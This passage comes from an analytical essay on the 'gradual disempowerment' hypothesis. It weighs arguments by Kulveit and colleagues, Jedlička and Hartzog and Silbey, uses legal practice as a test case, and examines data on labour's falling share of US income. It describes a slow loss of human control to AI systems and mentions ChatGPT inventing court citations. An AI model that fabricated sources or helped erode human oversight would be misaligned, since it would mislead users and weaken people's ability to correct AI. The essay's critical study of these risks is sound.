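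Hartzog and Silbey think AI harms an institution whether it is right or wrong. When it makes mistakes, staff must spend time repairing them, and when it doesn't, staff get less practice. Some of their claims about AI's limits are out of date, such as that it rarely produces original ideas, but their point about practice becomes more important as AI improves. Their conclusion that AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions" is much too strong for the mechanisms they describe, since accountancy survived even though calculators left accountants with less practice at adding up columns of figures.

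Managers may find out too late which skills their institution needs. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes a firm whose managers see AI producing good work, conclude that the firm no longer needs the underlying skill, and hire fewer beginners. They discover their mistake only when something breaks and nobody understands the system well enough to fix it. Rohde cites a 2025 experiment by METR in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they had been faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to AI's effect today. But these programmers misjudged how AI affected their own work over a few hours, and its effect on a profession over decades is harder to judge.

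### Would people resist?

Jedlička's main objection to Kulveit and colleagues, and to Kasirzadeh, is that their societies slide towards disaster without a fight. In both accounts, each loss makes the next more likely, and hardly anything pushes back. Jedlička thinks they leave out several things that would:

- People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true, just as a false rumour can cause a run on a bank.
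- People who lose work or status organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI.
- Countries have different laws and traditions. The European Union, for example, may be better able than the United States to protect people who lose their jobs.
- People may grow attached to AI companions and defend them, or resent AI that seems to limit their freedom and rebel against it.

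Jedlička suggests that social upheaval could come before the technology expected to cause it. If enough people expect AI to transform society, their reaction could redirect AI's development years before AI is capable of that transformation. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". People who heed a warning about disempowerment could then prevent what it predicts.

Kulveit and colleagues could answer much of this. They discuss resistance and devote a long part of their paper to ways of limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's. They also argue that an AI-equipped police force could prevent an uprising, as Jedlička acknowledges. Jedlička also concedes that one form of resistance, machine-breaking, often had only a short-lived effect. The screenwriters did win limits on how studios may use AI, but they won because the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect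 workers to lose this kind of bargaining power.

Differences between countries might not protect people's influence either. If cautious countries grow more slowly, the most powerful economies could be those where people have the least influence. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect many possible futures, but that does not make any particular one improbable. If every country faces the same pressure to automate, many different paths could lead to similar outcomes.

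Jedlička's own account is also hard to test, because it predicts both attachment and rebellion and does not specify when resistance succeeds. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts them, so the two sides might expect to see much the same thing for several decades.

### Legal research as a test

The main reply to all these arguments is that voters, courts and firms notice slow losses and correct them. The legal profession gives some idea of when this works.

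Commercial databases such as Lexis once offered law schools cheap access on condition that the schools train students to use them. The schools could have become dependent on a few companies for access to the law itself. According to Hartzog and Silbey, some responded by building free public collections of legal materials, such as Cornell's Legal Information Institute, and helped others do the same. This partly corrected the problem, though many law firms still pay for the commercial databases. The problem was fairly easy to correct because the threat was written into a contract and the people who saw it had the skill to build an alternative.

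Courts have also been quick to catch some of AI's mistakes. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The opposing lawyers had looked for the cases and could not find them. Adversarial courts are good at finding such errors because each side gains by exposing the other's.

No opponent gains by checking whether young lawyers are learning their trade. Suppose that from this year new lawyers let AI do the research and drafting that taught their seniors, and that 3% of lawyers retire and are replaced each year. After ten years, 74% of lawyers would still have the old training, and they could catch most of the mistakes. After thirty years, only 40% would have it. Few clients would have complained in the meantime, because their drafts were cheaper. A law firm that noticed the problem then would have fewer people left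 to teach the missing skills.

Whether this counts as a loss depends on what AI is compared with. Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, complains in a reply to Hartzog and Silbey that they compare AI with institutions as they are supposed to work. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer must choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. Paul Horwitz, who discusses the reply in a review for Jotwell, an online law journal, adds that trust in institutions and respect for their rules had been declining long before AI. A court system could therefore become accessible to more people while its lawyers became less skilled, and a single measure of how well it works would miss one of these changes.

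### What researchers could measure

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the economy's output comes from AI, how many major business decisions AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and how complicated laws have become. They admit it is hard to know what these figures should be. Laws were growing longer before AI, and a company might let AI make thousands of minor decisions while people still make the few that matter.

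Testing whether people can still change an outcome would be more informative. A benefits office could slip wrong AI recommendations into its caseworkers' files each year, count how many the caseworkers catch, and correct the rest before any claimant is affected. If the share they catch fell over the years, the office would be losing its ability to supervise AI, even if its ordinary work looked better than ever. The test would have to be fairly large. With 100 planted errors a year, a fall from 80% to 70% could easily happen by chance, but with 400 that would be very unlikely.

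For governments, researchers could measure how often the law follows within five years when most voters change their minds about an issue. They would need records from before AI for comparison, because governments have never followed public opinion very closely.

### Labour's share of American income

The figure people cite most often is labour's share of income. According to *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Gross domestic income is all the income earned from producing goods and services in the country. The year is on course to be the first since 1929 in which employees receive less than half of it.

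FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* gives the official yearly figures up to 2024.

| Period | Employees' share |
|---|---|
| 1929 | 49.5% |
| 1970 | 58.4% |
| 2000 | 56.6% |
| 2019 | 53.3% |
| 2022 | 51.7% |
| 2024 | 51.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% |

The decline fits the gradual disempowerment hypothesis well. People can become richer in absolute terms while their share shrinks. Since 2000, American output per hour has risen 66% while inflation-adjusted hourly pay has risen 25%, though part of that gap comes from using different measures of inflation. Fortune (2026) connects the falling share with a tax base and a political constituency that grow more slowly than the economy. Kulveit and colleagues would expect this slower growth to weaken a government's reasons to serve workers.

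But AI cannot have caused most of the fall since 1970, because about three-quarters of it had happened by 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year. Economists also blame cheap imports, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital, earlier kinds of automation and the rise of a few very profitable companies. The share has fallen much faster recently, by 2.3 points in about two years after 6.5 points over the previous 54. AI may have contributed by making chip and software companies extremely profitable, without replacing many workers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with less than a tenth of the staff.

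Each explanation predicts something else that researchers could look for.

| Explanation for the fall | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| AI is replacing paid work | Pay and hiring fall most in jobs where AI does the most |
| A few profitable companies have grown | The share falls mainly because sales move to those companies |
| Workers have lost bargaining power | Pay lags behind output even in jobs that AI hardly affects |
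| The AI investment boom has raised profits | The share recovers when competition reduces those profits |
| Some pay counts as profit | The fall shrinks when statisticians count business partners' earnings as pay |

The size of the fall also depends on the measure. Popular Information cites another official series, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in which labour's share fell 11 points, from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 7 points in the table. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America’s Income*, calculate that capital receives only 17% to 24% of gross income. Much of the rest goes to the self-employed, to taxes and to replacing worn-out equipment. ITIF, an American think tank, points out that the accounts treat homeowners as paying rent to themselves, and that rental income grew by 92% between 2015 and 2026 while wages and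 salaries grew by 68%.

However, rent probably doesn't explain much of the recent fall. Corporate profits before tax rose 4.2 points, from 9% of domestic income in the year before the pandemic to a record 13.2%, while employees' share fell 3.7 points over about the same period.

The first row of the longer table shows that workers received about the same share in 1929 as they do now. Over the next four decades, their share rose by almost nine points. A low share can therefore rise again, and it doesn't prove that people have lost control of their government. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that employers and armies badly needed people in those decades, and may not need them as much in the next four.

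### Noticing the loss and stopping it

Published statistics show that labour's share of income has fallen for half a century, and economists and politicians have argued about the decline throughout, so people have had every chance to notice it. The surveys of public opinion also suggest that people usually get the direction of social change right, even when they misjudge its size. Gradual disempowerment would therefore be fairly implausible if it required everybody to overlook what was happening.

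Firms can make themselves worse off by automating even if their owners foresee the result. Suppose ten firms in a town can each gain 10 a year by automating, but each time one does, all ten lose 2 a year in local sales because its former staff have less to spend. Each firm is 8 a year better off if it automates, whatever the others do. But if all ten automate, each gains 10 and loses 20, which leaves it 10 a year worse off than if none had.

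A law could stop them, so the argument also depends on governments failing to pass or enforce one. Kulveit and colleagues think governments will hesitate because their countries compete with one another, and that the more a restriction costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. Governments have overcome such pressures before. For example, nearly every country has banned child labour, although employers could have profited from it.

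American voters may now be pushing back. The Wall Street Journal article links the Democrats' large gains in the November 2026 elections partly to anger that pay was not keeping up with prices, and Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that the party won back control of Congress. Voters were reacting more to this year's prices than to a fifty-year trend, but their reaction could still change the trend. If Congress now tries hard to raise labour's share and fails, that will be better evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument than the decline so far. The decline shows only that nobody stopped it, perhaps because voters liked cheap imports and rising share prices.

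The argument therefore depends much more on people being unable to stop the change than on their failing to notice it. Noticing matters mainly because people who waited until the loss was obvious would have less power to reverse it. If the share of the economy's work that people do fell by 3% a year, a general strike would stop 74% of production after ten years, 47% after twenty-five and 22% after fifty. If AI compressed decades of change into a few years, people would also have less time to act.
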